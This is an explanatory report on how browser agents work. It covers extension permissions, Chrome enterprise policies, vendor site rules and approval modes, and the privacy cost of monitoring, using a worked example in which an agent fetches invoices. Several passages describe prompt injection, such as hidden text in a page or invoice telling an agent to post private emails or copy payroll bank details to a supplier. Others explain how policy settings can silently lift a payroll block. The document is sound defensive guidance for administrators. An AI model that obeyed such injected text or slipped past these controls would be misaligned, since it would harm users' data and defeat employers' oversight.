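# Browser agents: permissions, policy controls, action logs and the privacy cost of monitoring

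## How a browser agent works and who can observe it

A browser agent is an AI model together with the web browser it operates. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out by opening pages, clicking, typing and moving between sites. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer such agents. In a typical request from *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025), a user asks the agent to find the best sushi restaurant nearby, check their calendar and book a table for when they're free that weekend. To do this, the agent has to visit sites the user never named, read the user's location and calendar, and change a record on a restaurant's server. Chat assistants that summarise an open page but cannot click on anything are not browser agents.

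Whoever is responsible for a browser agent, whether the user or the user's employer, will want to limit which sites it can visit and check afterwards what it did. But the agent often works in a browser that a person also uses, and in that person's accounts, so a record of the agent's activity can easily include the person's. How well the limits hold and how much the records reveal both depend on where the parts of the agent run.

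### The agent loop

Ukani and colleagues break the operation of a browser agent into four steps:

1. Software attached to the browser describes the current page to the model.
2. The model returns an action, such as entering text in a field, clicking a link or going to a new page.
3. The browser executes the action.
4. The loop either ends or starts again with the page as it now stands.

The description in step 1 takes different forms. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, reads page text and takes screenshots, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Chrome prepares a more structured description for Google's Gemini models. *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, an analysis by the search-marketing agency Dejan, describes a component that goes through a page's layout and gives each heading, button and table cell an identifier, a position and a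 note of how a user can interact with it. The component then converts this information into plain text for the model. The loop repeats the description as the work goes on, so a task of thirty clicks can send the model about thirty descriptions of the screen, including material unrelated to the task.

Some websites now publish tools that an agent can call directly, for example to search or update content, using a proposed standard called WebMCP. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* presents these tools as an alternative to relying only on clicks and typing. The loop is the same, but the action in step 2 is a call to the site's own function.

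People can also intervene. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini displays a plan and waits for the user to press a start button before it begins a task in Chrome, and that the user can later stop the task or take it over. The useful time for any such check is between steps 2 and 3, when the model has chosen an action but the browser has not yet performed it, because after step 3 the form may already be on somebody else's server.

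### Sessions, origins and prompt injection

When a person signs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a small piece of data called a cookie, which the browser sends back with every later request. Until the signed-in session ends, the site treats requests that carry the cookie as coming from the account holder, so an agent working in the same browser needs no password. Google says that auto browse, the agent feature of Gemini in Chrome, can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is signed in.

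Browsers normally keep sites apart by origin, meaning the protocol, host and port of a web address, such as https://example.com. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read a page from another, so a shopping site in one tab cannot read the bank statement in the next. An agent crosses this boundary because much of its job is carrying information between sites. Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, warns in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an attacker who takes over an unrestricted agent could in effect bypass the separation. The damage could be severe in a local browser, where the attacker could steal data from sites the user is signed in to.

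The most likely way to take over an agent is prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text placed in a page or message for an instruction from its user. Agents are exposed to this because the model needs the page's content to choose its next action, and that content may come from anyone. Parker calls the planning model "inherently vulnerable" for this reason and names malicious sites, third-party frames and user reviews as possible sources of hostile text. Even an honest shop's site can therefore carry an attack in its customer comments. In one example on Google's help page, injected text tells the agent to take private information from a user's emails and post it on a public website. Ukani and colleagues cite earlier research in which injected text made agents copy files off the user's machine or leak cookies and credentials.

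### Three arrangements

An extension is an add-on program that changes what a browser can do, and a host extension lets an agent read and control pages in an ordinary browser. Claude in Chrome works this way in the user's own copy of Google Chrome, and so does OpenAI's extension. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the extension for tasks that require being signed in to sites such as Gmail, Salesforce or a company's internal tools. The browser runs on the user's computer, and the model runs on the vendor's servers. Anthropic's side panel, where the user types requests next to the open page, now runs as a cloud session on most paid plans, and the conversation is available from the user's other devices.

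Other agents come built into a browser. With Chrome's auto browse, a model in the cloud chooses the clicks and the user's device carries them out, as 9to5Google (2026) reported. According to TechSpot, Chrome streams all of the agent's page interactions to Google's servers for processing. OpenAI's desktop app also contains a browser, but it keeps its own cookies and sign-ins and does not use the Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. An agent in a separate browser like this has only the accounts that the person signs in to there, while an agent in the person's everyday browser inherits their open accounts.

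A vendor can also run the browser on its own machines, alongside the model. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer that can keep working after the user closes their laptop. It has no access to the tabs, history, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the user's device. That separation weakens as users sign in to websites inside the cloud browser. They do this through a form whose contents the model does not see, according to OpenAI. Each session then stays available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so over some months a cloud browser could gain access to a fair number of a person's accounts.

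Ukani and colleagues note that the browser, the model or both may run locally or remotely. In the Google, OpenAI and Anthropic products described here, the model runs on remote servers in all three arrangements, and only the browser's location differs. That location can change during a task. For example, Google's Gemini Spark, an assistant that can use auto browse, works in the user's local Chrome while the device is awake and may switch to a remote browser if the user shuts the device down.

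Extensions have become more important in 2026 because OpenAI shut down its own browser, Atlas. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, put the browser at ten months old. It closed on 9 August, and OpenAI directed its users to the desktop app and a Chrome extension in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) show that by the end of that month the extension also worked in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi, so an employer that has standardised on one of those browsers may now find the agent running in it.

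### Where an action can be seen or stopped

When an agent works through a host extension, each click passes from the model through the vendor's servers, the extension, the browser and the network to the website.

The vendor's servers receive the prompts, page text and screenshots sent to the model, as well as the model's answers. OpenAI says it stores whatever enters the model's context, such as page text, screenshots and the commands the model issued, but keeps no separate complete record of what its extension does in Chrome. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists the data Google collects, including the page context and web address from Chrome and information about the steps taken in a task. For remote browsers, it adds screen captures and the cookies that keep a user signed in to websites. A vendor can also halt work from its servers. According to OpenAI's release notes for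 GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026, the company monitors for cases in which an agent may have misread its instructions, and may then pause or stop the conversation.

The host extension turns the model's choice into a click on the page. It can delay an action until the user approves it, and OpenAI's extension by default shows an approval request before it interacts with each new website. The extension's technical capabilities depend on the permissions the browser has granted it, usually a long list. An employer can install a second extension to monitor the same pages.

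The browser executes every action, whichever program ordered it, so it is a natural place to enforce rules that an agent's own software should not be able to waive. It also keeps its own traces of the agent's activity, such as the special icon that marks sites Gemini visited in Chrome's history. Closing the tab stops an ordinary auto browse task. With Gemini Spark, pressing Stop in the side panel ends the browsing in that tab, but Google warns that Gemini may then look for another way to finish the task, possibly in a remote browser. To cancel the whole task, the user has to press a different stop button in Spark's text box.

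An employer that monitors its office network can usually tell which sites a computer contacts, and can block them, but encryption stops it from reading the pages or form entries unless it has also configured the computer to allow decryption. Even then, an agent's request may look just like a person's.

The last observer is the website's operator, who receives the request, knows which account it came from and can refuse it. OpenAI acknowledges that some sites block its cloud browser even when the same pages open normally on the user's own machine. A host extension is harder for the operator to detect because its requests come from the customer's usual browser, with the customer's usual cookies.

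An employer can't see most of what an agent does in a cloud browser. The office network carries the employee's conversation with the vendor, but not the traffic to the sites the agent visits. The employee's own browser shows at most a chat window. Only the vendor and the websites can observe the clicks as they happen, so an employer that wants to know about them has to get the information from one or the other.

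### Who may be watching

Five parties have an interest in what passes these points. One is the monitoring vendor, a company that sells employers software for recording or controlling what happens in browsers. It may have no connection with the maker of the agent.

| Party | Where it can observe | What it can do about an action |
|---|---|---|
| User | The agent's panel, the open tabs, the browser history | Approve, take over or stop |
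| Employer | Browsers and networks it manages, the agent's administrator settings | Block a site, an extension or the whole agent |
| Agent vendor | Its servers, and its own extension or browser | Refuse, pause or ask the user first |
| Monitoring vendor | Wherever the employer installs its product | Record, alert or block under the employer's rules |
| Website operator | Its own pages and servers | Refuse the request or end the session |

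How much an employer can control and see depends heavily on what it has paid for and set up. Anthropic lets the owners of Team and Enterprise accounts decide whether employees can install Claude in Chrome and which sites it may access. Google promotes its business version of Chrome by pointing to how much information a managed browser already holds about an employee's day, including shared tabs, open documents and the work applications in use. That information helps an employer apply sensible rules to an agent, but it also shows the employer what the employee is doing.

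The type of account changes what the agent's vendor may do with the same data. For organisations on a qualifying Workspace plan, Google promises in *Gemini in Chrome* that, without permission, people will not review the content and Google will not use it to train models outside the customer's domain. In its consumer notice, Google says that human reviewers look at some of the data and advises people not to enter anything confidential. An employee who opens a personal account at work, perhaps because the company has not enabled the agent, comes under the consumer terms. These are vendors' descriptions of their own conduct. Ukani and colleagues tested the agents' behaviour from outside and found at least one privacy vulnerability in every agent they examined.

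### Three invoices

Suppose an employee in a company's purchasing department asks a browser agent to fetch three invoices from a supplier's portal and enter them in the company's expense system. OpenAI lists a similar task, reconciling invoices and updating accounting records, among the uses of its cloud browser. The agent has to find the invoices, open or download them, copy the amounts, dates and reference numbers into a form, and submit three entries.

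The employee is signed in to the portal and the expense system. In other tabs of the same browser, the employee is also signed in to company email and to payroll, where salary, bank details and home address are one or two clicks away. Each of the four services has a different origin. The errand requires the portal and the expense system but not payroll, and it requires email only if the portal sends a sign-in code there.

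## The browser permissions an agent's extension needs

If the purchasing employee's agent works through a host extension, the employee determined its technical access to payroll when they installed the extension and accepted Chrome's warnings. That access doesn't depend on the invoices. Chrome offers narrower grants, but they are poorly suited to software that has to move between sites on its own.

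### How Chrome grants permissions

Every Chrome extension has a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the extension needs. Google's *Declare permissions* describes several kinds of entry. Some name browser functions from a fixed list, such as managing downloads. Others, called host permissions, name websites by a pattern that can cover a single site, all of a company's subdomains or the whole web. With host permission for a site, an extension can insert scripts into the site's pages, read its cookies and change its network requests, although it usually also needs a separate permission for each of these functions.

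Chrome grants an extension's required permissions together at installation. The user sees a list of warnings and either accepts them all or goes without the extension. A developer can also make access to a function or site optional, so that the extension requests it when the user turns on a feature that needs it. Google recommends this because extensions then run with fewer permissions. Required permissions are convenient for developers, who can count on having them.

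The narrowest permission is activeTab. According to Google, it gives an extension access to the current tab when the user invokes the extension, for example by clicking its icon or pressing its keyboard shortcut. Access lasts while the tab stays on the same site and ends when the tab goes to a different site or closes. Chrome shows no warning for activeTab at installation. Google gives the example of an extension that users occasionally click to save clippings from web pages. Without activeTab, the extension would need permanent access to every website, and anyone who compromised it would get all of that access. If it used activeTab instead, the attacker would have to wait for the user to invoke it.

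Other grants last much longer. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains that the browser keeps a record of every permission the user has granted an extension and not revoked. If an extension gives up an optional permission and later requests it again, Chrome does not ask the user a second time. Approving an extension on one device usually enables it on the user's other devices too.

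When an extension updates, Chrome disables it and asks for fresh consent only if the new version would produce a warning the user has not already accepted. Some powerful permissions produce no warning. Google's reference list has none for the permissions to insert scripts or read cookies, because the warning comes from the host permissions they depend on. An extension that already had access to all sites could therefore add cookie access in an update without the user noticing.

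### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic lists fifteen permissions that a user must grant to install Claude in Chrome, with a reason for each. OpenAI lists eight warnings that Chrome may show when a user installs its extension. The lists are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's would omit permissions that produce no warning. Both extensions have a wide reach, and OpenAI's had 7 million users in October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026).

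Of the fifteen permissions Anthropic's extension requests, a few give it most of its power and several are minor. The minor ones let it appear in a side panel, play a sound when it needs attention, read the screen size so clicks land in the right place, and identify itself to Anthropic's servers.

The most important permission is debugger, which Anthropic says Claude uses to click, type and take screenshots. According to Google's *chrome.debugger*, the extension attaches to a tab and sends it commands through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), the interface that developers use to inspect and test pages. The protocol groups its commands into domains, such as Input, Page, Network and Storage. Google withholds some domains from extensions for security reasons but leaves 27 available. These domains also let an extension monitor a page's network traffic, debug its scripts and rewrite its contents.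 Anthropic does not cite any of these uses as a reason for wanting the permission.

The debugger permission also works without any host permission, as Google notes, so Chrome shows two warnings for it, one about the debugger itself and one that reads "Read and change all your data on all websites". Chrome lets users withhold an installed extension's access to some of the sites it requested, but this control works on host permissions. A user who has limited an agent to one site in Chrome's menus may have limited it less than they think, because the debugger does not need those permissions.

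The scripting permission lets an extension insert code into a page. Anthropic says Claude needs it to read the text of web pages. The same permission lets an extension change pages, and Google's sample extension uses it to turn the background red. It works only where the extension has a host permission or a temporary activeTab grant. The host permission for OpenAI's extension covers all websites. Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions* tells users that such access extends to every page they visit, gives a bank account as one example, and rates the alert as medium. An agent's maker can fairly argue for such broad access because it cannot know in advance where a user will send the agent.

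The tabs and webNavigation permissions can both reveal which pages a person has visited, and Chrome's warning for each is "Read your browsing history". Anthropic says the tabs permission lets Claude open, close and switch between tabs, but according to Google an extension can usually do those things without it. The permission adds access to details such as each tab's address and title. An agent needs these to tell the expense system from the mailbox, but a title can also reveal a search query or the subject of an open email. The webNavigation permission reports moves from page to page. Anthropic uses it to intervene when the user is on a high-risk website, so this safety feature depends on following the user's browsing.

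The third is the history permission, which gives access to the stored record of past browsing. It is on OpenAI's list but not Anthropic's. OpenAI labels the use of history an elevated risk because the record can contain search terms, internal company addresses and activity from the person's other signed-in devices. Its agent therefore asks the user each time before consulting the history, and the user cannot choose to allow this permanently. OpenAI's software imposes these limits. Chrome's permission does not include them, and it lets an extension change the history as well as read it.

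The downloads permission lets Claude save files from websites and open them, which is how it might collect the three invoices. Chrome's warning for this permission, "Manage your downloads", does not distinguish files the agent downloaded from files the user downloaded. Before the agent in OpenAI's extension can upload a file from the computer, the user has to open the extension's details page in Chrome and turn on access to file addresses. If the user leaves this setting off, Chrome itself enforces the limit.

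Finally, nativeMessaging lets an extension exchange messages with other programs on the computer. Anthropic's list describes it as preparation for working with Claude Desktop and Claude Code "once we enable that capability", although the same guide already explains how to control the browser from both. The user grants the permission at installation, whether or not the feature exists yet. OpenAI's extension also depends on such a connection, and its troubleshooting advice covers what to do if the other program is missing. Chrome's permissions don't control what a desktop program does with page content after receiving it.

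### An ordinary extension, an agent and a monitor

These lists are easier to judge next to those of other extensions. SchoolAI, which makes AI tools for schools, publishes the permissions of an extension that works mainly on the page a user has open. Runlayer's *Browser extension* documents a product that employers use to monitor conversations on AI chat sites.

| | SchoolAI | Claude in Chrome | Runlayer |
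|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help with documents and lessons, record notes | Carry out tasks across websites | Record and screen conversations with AI tools |
| Sites it can reach | Google, Microsoft and SchoolAI sites; the current tab after a click; others one at a time if the user agrees | All sites, through the debugger permission | About twenty AI chat services, but it may be present on other HTTPS pages |
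| What it can do to a page | Insert scripts | Insert scripts, click, type, take screenshots | Read prompts and answers; mask or block prompts on most supported services |
| Link to programs outside the browser | None | Claude Desktop and Claude Code | A program that identifies the computer's user |
| What starts it | Mostly an action by the user | A request or a schedule | Use of a supported chat page |
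| Who normally installs it | The user or the school | The user or the employer | The employer |

SchoolAI's extension is by far the narrowest of the three, with no debugger, history, downloads or nativeMessaging permission. It shows that a fairly capable AI product can ask for site access a little at a time, though its access isn't confined to the current tab. SchoolAI says the extension does not request access to browsing history, which is correct for the history permission. But the extension does request tabs and webNavigation, for which Chrome's warning is "Read your browsing history", so a school that compared the two statements could reasonably be confused.

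Runlayer's guide describes functions more than permissions, but the functions imply a good deal of access. To mask a customer's account number before it reaches a chatbot, the extension has to read what the employee typed and change what the page sends. The activeTab permission wouldn't work for this, because monitoring can't depend on the monitored employee switching it on. Runlayer says that its extension does not capture conversations on unknown pages, even where it is present, but this too is a vendor's statement about how it uses its access.

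A monitoring extension needs less access if it watches only a fixed list of sites. Oso, a competing product, watches known AI web apps and names nine of them. However, the list would have to grow as new tools appear, and a browser agent does most of its work outside chat sites. To record what an agent clicked in the supplier's portal, a monitoring extension would need access to that portal, and to record the agent's other work, it would need access to every site the agent used. An employer worried about one extension with access to every page may therefore end up installing a second with similarly broad access.

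Employees have even less say over Runlayer's extension. Runlayer relies on forced installation, which adds the extension without any action by employees and prevents them from removing it. They do not sign in to the extension and cannot change its settings.

### Permanent access for a ten-minute task

The invoice task requires access to two origins for perhaps ten minutes. The installed extension can reach all four services in the employee's open tabs and every other site the employee uses. It keeps that access after submitting the last invoice, until somebody removes or restricts the extension.

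Vendors add their own checks to Chrome's permissions. OpenAI says its agent applies confirmations, allowlists and blocklists before using a website or the browsing history, whatever Chrome has granted. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a menu next to the chat box where users choose a permission mode. If the agent tried to open payroll during the invoice errand, OpenAI's default settings would require approval, unless the employee had already allowed that site permanently. But the vendor's software performs this check, and Chrome itself treats clicks in payroll and the portal as equally authorised.

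How much the extension's permissions matter depends on what goes wrong. If an invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to open payroll and copy the employee's bank details into the supplier's portal, the model might obey. An approval step that runs as ordinary code, separate from the model, should still stop the agent and ask the employee, who would presumably notice that handling invoices doesn't require payroll access.

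If a bug made the extension skip the approval step, or an attacker took over the extension, the vendor's checks would fail because they are part of the extension. Chrome would then carry out the attacker's commands on the payroll page. Only a limit imposed from outside the extension would help. Google's argument for activeTab is based on this kind of failure, which the vendors' confirmations do little to address.

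If vendors requested only activeTab, the agent would lose access each time it moved to a new site and would have to wait for another click. That might be tolerable for the invoice task, which involves only two sites. In a task like Ukani and colleagues' sushi booking, the agent has to find the sites itself, so the user would have to keep clicking. Nobody would be there to click during a scheduled task, which Claude in Chrome also offers.

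Optional host permissions look more promising. The extension could request each new site through Chrome, as SchoolAI's does, and Chrome would enforce the user's choice. But the permission would last beyond the task. Even if the extension gave it up afterwards, it could regain it without a new prompt. Permissions for individual sites also would not restrict the debugger, which needs no host permission. Chrome offers access to one tab after a click, or access that lasts until someone withdraws it, but nothing designed to last for one task.

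So Chrome's limitations explain part of the mismatch. The case for some of the permissions is weaker, though. OpenAI's agent already asks the user each time before it consults the browsing history. Making history an optional Chrome permission would add one more prompt for people who use the feature, and the extension would never have access to everyone else's history.

### Narrowing the grant with Chrome's policies

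An employer that manages its employees' browsers can set its own restrictions on an extension. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* describes the main tool, a policy that sets default rules for all extensions and separate rules for particular ones. The policy applies to managed copies of Chrome on Windows, Mac and Linux.

The bluntest rules concern installation. An administrator can allow an extension, forbid it, remove existing copies, or install it automatically and decide whether employees can turn it off. Anthropic suggests using such tools to limit who can install Claude in Chrome during a pilot. Anthropic also supports a Chrome policy that restricts which organisation the extension can be used with, so an employer can keep staff from running it at work under a personal account. When an agent or a monitoring tool is installed automatically, the employee never goes through the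 installation prompt, so only the administrator has weighed up the permissions.

The second kind of rule blocks permissions. If an extension requires a blocked permission, employees cannot install it, and copies they already have stop loading. An administrator therefore cannot use this rule to remove the debugger from an extension that requires it and keep the rest. Anthropic requires the debugger permission for installation, so blocking it disables Claude in Chrome entirely, including functions such as summarising a page that might need only scripting. Blocking the debugger would presumably disable OpenAI's extension too, because its debugger warning appears at installation.

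If an administrator blocks an optional permission, the extension still installs, and Chrome automatically declines any request for that permission. According to the guide for Summarize, another AI extension, an administrator can block nativeMessaging. This cuts the extension off from its helper program on the computer, but it still works through its direct connection to the AI service.

OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* explains that administrators can turn off full CDP access, for particular sites or altogether, while leaving the agent available. This setting limits how OpenAI's software uses the debugger permission, but Chrome still grants that permission. A company that wants the browser to enforce a limit can block the debugger permission for extensions by default and make an exception for the one agent it has approved. Other agents that require the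 permission then can't be installed.

Blocking hosts comes closest to limiting an agent to the sites a particular job requires. Google's *Prevent Chrome extensions from altering webpages* explains how an administrator can block an extension on every site and then list exceptions, as in its example of a company that allows Google Translate only on certain sites. For the purchasing department, the exceptions would be the supplier's portal and the expense system. Email and payroll would stay blocked, even if the employee had clicked "always allow" in the agent's own settings. Administrators can also set different lists for different departments.

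The wording of this policy leaves it unclear whether a block covers the debugger, the main tool of an agent's extension. Chromium's *Extension Settings Full Description* says that a block covers inserting scripts, viewing and altering cookies and network requests, and similar functions, but it does not name the debugger. Android Enterprise Community's *Managing extensions via Chrome Enterprise Core* uses a payroll site as its example and tells administrators that extensions will no longer be able to read or change data there. Digital Matters likewise recommends Chrome's policy for keeping OpenAI's extension out of payroll and payment systems. An administrator can check in a few minutes by asking the agent to read a blocked page.

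Even if the block holds, it is fairly coarse. Each list can hold 100 entries, and each entry covers a whole host. If a company's payslips and expense claims are on the same host, Chrome's policy cannot give the agent access to only one of them. A portal that sends users to a separate sign-in site may need that site on the list too. The policy also cannot tie access to a task, so the agent can open the portal even when there are no invoices to fetch.

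Installing a monitor can also undo these rules. Runlayer warns that Chrome takes each extension policy only from the highest-priority source, without combining sources. One of Runlayer's optional settings writes its own version of the policy on an employee's Mac, which overrides the rules the company has set in Google's administration console, including its list of blocked extensions. Runlayer leaves this setting off by default and offers a way to install its extension through the company's existing policy. At some customers, however, Runlayer's forced installation displaced another extension policy, and Chrome removed and reinstalled their extensions from Okta, a sign-in service, logging users out each time.

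Policies also apply only to the browsers an employer manages, and a company that allows OpenAI's extension in more than one browser needs rules for each. Runlayer notes that on a managed computer with a work profile, Microsoft Edge does not apply extension policy to a profile signed in with a personal Microsoft account.

### Agents that need no extension

An agent built into a browser doesn't use the extension permission system. Auto browse is part of Chrome, so it has no extension manifest and no installation prompt warning about access to the debugger or all websites. Chrome's extension policies don't apply to it either, so an employer has to use whatever separate controls Google provides.

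The same is true of the browsers inside desktop apps. Anthropic has begun adding one to Claude Desktop. It needs no separate installation, and Claude uses it by default unless the user already has the Chrome extension. It is off by default for Enterprise customers, and its switch is in a different part of the settings from the one for Claude in Chrome. Staff at a company that forbids the Chrome extension may therefore still be able to use Claude to operate websites.

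A separate browser starts without the employee's payroll session. But OpenAI lets people import cookies, passwords and history from their usual browser into the one in its desktop app, unless an administrator prevents it. An employee who imports everything may bring the payroll sign-in too.

An agent can also operate the ordinary browser without an extension by controlling the computer's mouse and keyboard, which OpenAI calls Computer Use. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI's site rules for browsers do not apply when ChatGPT works this way. Chrome's rules for extensions would not apply either, since Chrome receives the clicks as if the employee had made them. Administrators can turn Computer Use off or restrict it to selected applications, and a company that relies on blocked hosts to protect payroll should probably exclude Chrome from the allowed applications.

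## Site rules and approvals set in advance

Chrome's extension policies can block an agent from an entire host, but they can't allow downloads from a site while blocking uploads to it. OpenAI and Anthropic also give administrators settings, some of which are more specific than Chrome's. The main one is the site rule, which allows or blocks an agent on a given site or limits what it may do there. Administrators write site rules before anyone knows what the task will be, and the vendor's software applies them. If the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, the agent asks a person for approval.

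### OpenAI's controls for administrators

OpenAI groups its settings into policies. An administrator can write a baseline policy for the whole workspace and targeted policies for selected groups, such as a finance department. Policies contain requirements, which employees cannot relax, and defaults, which they can change. A block on payroll therefore belongs among the requirements. If an administrator leaves a setting as "Not configured", its value comes from another policy that applies to the employee or from OpenAI's product default.

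The administrator sets default site access to Allow or Block and then adds exceptions. Each exception names an origin or uses a pattern that covers several hosts. A default of Allow leaves every unlisted site open, including sites nobody at the company has heard of. A default of Block closes them, but somebody has to add a rule whenever a job requires a new site.

Each rule has separate settings for site access, uploads, downloads and CDP, the debugging interface. For the invoice errand, an administrator could let the agent download from the supplier's portal but not upload to it, and upload to the expense system but not download from it. A setting left at "Default" takes the policy's value for sites in general.

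When several site rules match the same address, Block overrides the others, separately for each permission. If one rule blocks uploads to all of a company's subdomains and another allows uploads to the expense system on one of them, the agent can't upload to the expense system, because the narrower rule gets no priority. An administrator who wants to block everything except the expense system should set the default to Block and allow that one site, because a blocking rule that covers the site would override the exception.

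The agent may still need an employee's approval before it uses an allowed site, because an Allow rule doesn't approve anything on the employee's behalf. An employee's approval can't override an administrator's block.

### How a payroll block can disappear

OpenAI's software processes policies from top to bottom, and more than one can apply to the same employee. If an administrator has set a policy to "Stops after match" and it applies to an employee, the software skips all the policies below it, including the baseline.

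Suppose the purchasing employee belongs to the finance group, and the company has these two policies:

| Order | Policy | Default site access | Site rules | Stops after match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance group | Allow | Allow the supplier's portal and the expense system | Yes |
| 2 | Baseline for everyone | Allow | Block payroll | No |

The agent now tries to open payroll:

1. The software begins with the finance policy, which applies because the employee is in the group.
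2. That policy has no rule for payroll's origin, so payroll gets the default, Allow.
3. The "Stops after match" setting ends the process there, and the software never reaches the baseline.
4. The only rule that blocks payroll is in the baseline. No Block rule is left to take precedence, and the agent can open payroll, subject to any approval it still needs.

The block still works for everyone outside finance, so an administrator who tests it from an IT account will see nothing wrong. The employees who lose the protection may well be the ones with the most access to payroll records.

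The simplest fix is to repeat the payroll block in the finance policy, but the administrator then has to remember to copy any block later added to the baseline. A safer fix is to change the finance policy's default to Block and keep the two Allow rules, which blocks payroll without a separate rule.

Turning off "Stops after match" would bring the baseline back, but it may not be enough. OpenAI says that Block wins among matching site rules but doesn't make clear whether this holds between rules in different policies. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* (June 2026 version) gives some reason for caution. It explains how Codex, the OpenAI coding agent whose policies also govern browser use, merges requirements from the cloud with those stored on the computer. If a higher-priority source fills in a field, even with an empty list, lower-priority sources cannot change it. If the software treated a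 policy's site rules as one field in the same way, the finance group's list would replace the baseline's. To check, an administrator can preview the policy for a member of the finance group, as OpenAI recommends, and then ask that person's agent to open payroll.

A correct policy also has to reach the employee's computer. In the June version, Codex looked for a valid stored copy of the company's cloud requirements and, if it found none, tried to fetch them from OpenAI. If the fetch failed, Codex ran without them. OpenAI may have changed this since. Local requirements, which are set on the computer itself, offer some protection and can turn off browser use altogether. Because cloud requirements take priority over local ones, a company could in principle turn browser use off locally and on in the cloud, so that the agent could browse only after the cloud requirements had loaded.

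### Anthropic's lists and approval modes

Anthropic lets employers set an allowlist of sites that Claude may access and a blocklist of sites it should never access, whatever the other settings. Both lists cover the Chrome extension and the browser built into Claude Desktop. They add to the categories of site that Anthropic blocks by default. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it over time.

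The lists limit only where Claude can go and act. If an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads, with a banner saying that the organisation has blocked the site, but Claude's tools do not work on it. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic describes no separate settings for uploads and downloads.

Within these limits, users of Claude in Chrome choose one of Anthropic's three approval modes:

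- **Manually approve.** Claude proposes a plan that names the websites it will use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works independently within it, but asks before using any other site or taking a sensitive step such as downloading a file.
- **Automatically approve.** Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when needed. After repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step.
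- **Skip all approvals.** Claude does not pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

In its short description of the manual mode, Anthropic says the mode pauses before each action, but the approved plan allows some actions without a pause. Someone who chose this mode to watch every click could be surprised.

Anthropic also says Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information into websites. This seems to conflict with a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask, and Anthropic does not explain how the two fit together. Until it does, an employer should probably not count on these prompts appearing when an employee has chosen to skip approvals.

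Other actions are prohibited even if the user permits them. Claude may not make purchases or other financial transactions, create accounts, handle sensitive card or identity data, delete things permanently or change system files. It also may not download files from untrusted sources or carry out instructions from emails or web content.

### Limits that code can check

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. Ordinary code can check a page's address against a list, even if a prompt injection has manipulated the model. That kind of check can't determine whether clicking a button marked "Continue" will spend the user's money.

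| Limit | What code can check | What takes judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off payroll | The page's address | Nothing, if the rule names the right origin |
| Ask before downloading a file | Whether a download is starting | Nothing |
| Avoid files from untrusted sources | The source's address, against a list | Whether to trust an unlisted source |
| Ask before entering sensitive information | Familiar formats, such as card numbers | Whether a name, a figure or a sentence is sensitive in this form |
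| Make no purchases | The addresses of known payment pages | Whether a click commits the user to pay |
| Ignore instructions in pages and emails | Very little | Whether an action serves the user's request or somebody else's |

The table shows what code could do, but Anthropic does not specify which of its listed prohibitions a separate program enforces and which depend on the model's training. An employer therefore cannot tell from the list whether the ban on purchases would still hold after a successful prompt injection. OpenAI's settings for sites, uploads and downloads all concern events that code can recognise. OpenAI describes them as restrictions that no approval can override, but does not explain how they work.

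Even the invoice errand involves the limits that require judgment. The supplier's portal may have an instruction to click a link to download an invoice, and the invoice may have one to quote a reference number. The agent has to follow both to do its job, so the ban on following instructions from web content makes sense only if the model can distinguish these from an instruction to send the supplier the employee's bank details. The ban on financial transactions is also unclear. Submitting an expense claim doesn't move money immediately, but it is a request for the company to pay.

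OpenAI's cloud browser relies on a similar judgment. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the user's settings determine which websites ChatGPT can access, but consequential actions require separate confirmation. Deciding which actions are consequential requires more information than the website's address.

### How long an approval lasts

An approval can cover anything from a single click to the whole web. On sites where Claude in Chrome has to ask about every action, the user can approve one action at a time, which Anthropic calls the safest option. The user can instead always allow actions on the site. Claude is still supposed to ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation, but Anthropic warns that it may take unintended actions elsewhere on the site.

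OpenAI's ordinary website approvals last for either a turn (the agent's work in response to one message) or a thread (the whole conversation), and administrators can set which. If the purchasing employee approves the supplier's portal for one turn, the agent can fetch the three invoices but has to ask again after the next message. An approval for the thread would still apply if the employee returned to the conversation a week later and asked the agent to change an order.

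Users can also save an "Always allow" approval for a site, which lasts until they remove it. Another setting, "always allow browser content", stops the agent from asking about websites at all, and OpenAI labels it an elevated risk. OpenAI's cloud browser has a middle option, in which ChatGPT checks a site for relevance and risk and then approves it automatically.

Administrators can decide whether employees may save approvals, site by site or across all sites. A company might reasonably let employees save one for a supplier's portal but not for email. OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about approvals for browsing history. The guide to its Chrome extension rules out permanent approval, but its page for administrators lists history among the capabilities that employees may be able to approve across all websites. Administrators should therefore check the setting instead of relying on the guide.

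### Approval fatigue

Short approvals protect people only if they read what they are approving. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published figures on this come from coding agents, which ask before running commands on a computer. Most people may find clicks on a website easier to understand than commands, so the figures may not apply exactly to browser agents, but the problem of repeated prompts is the same.

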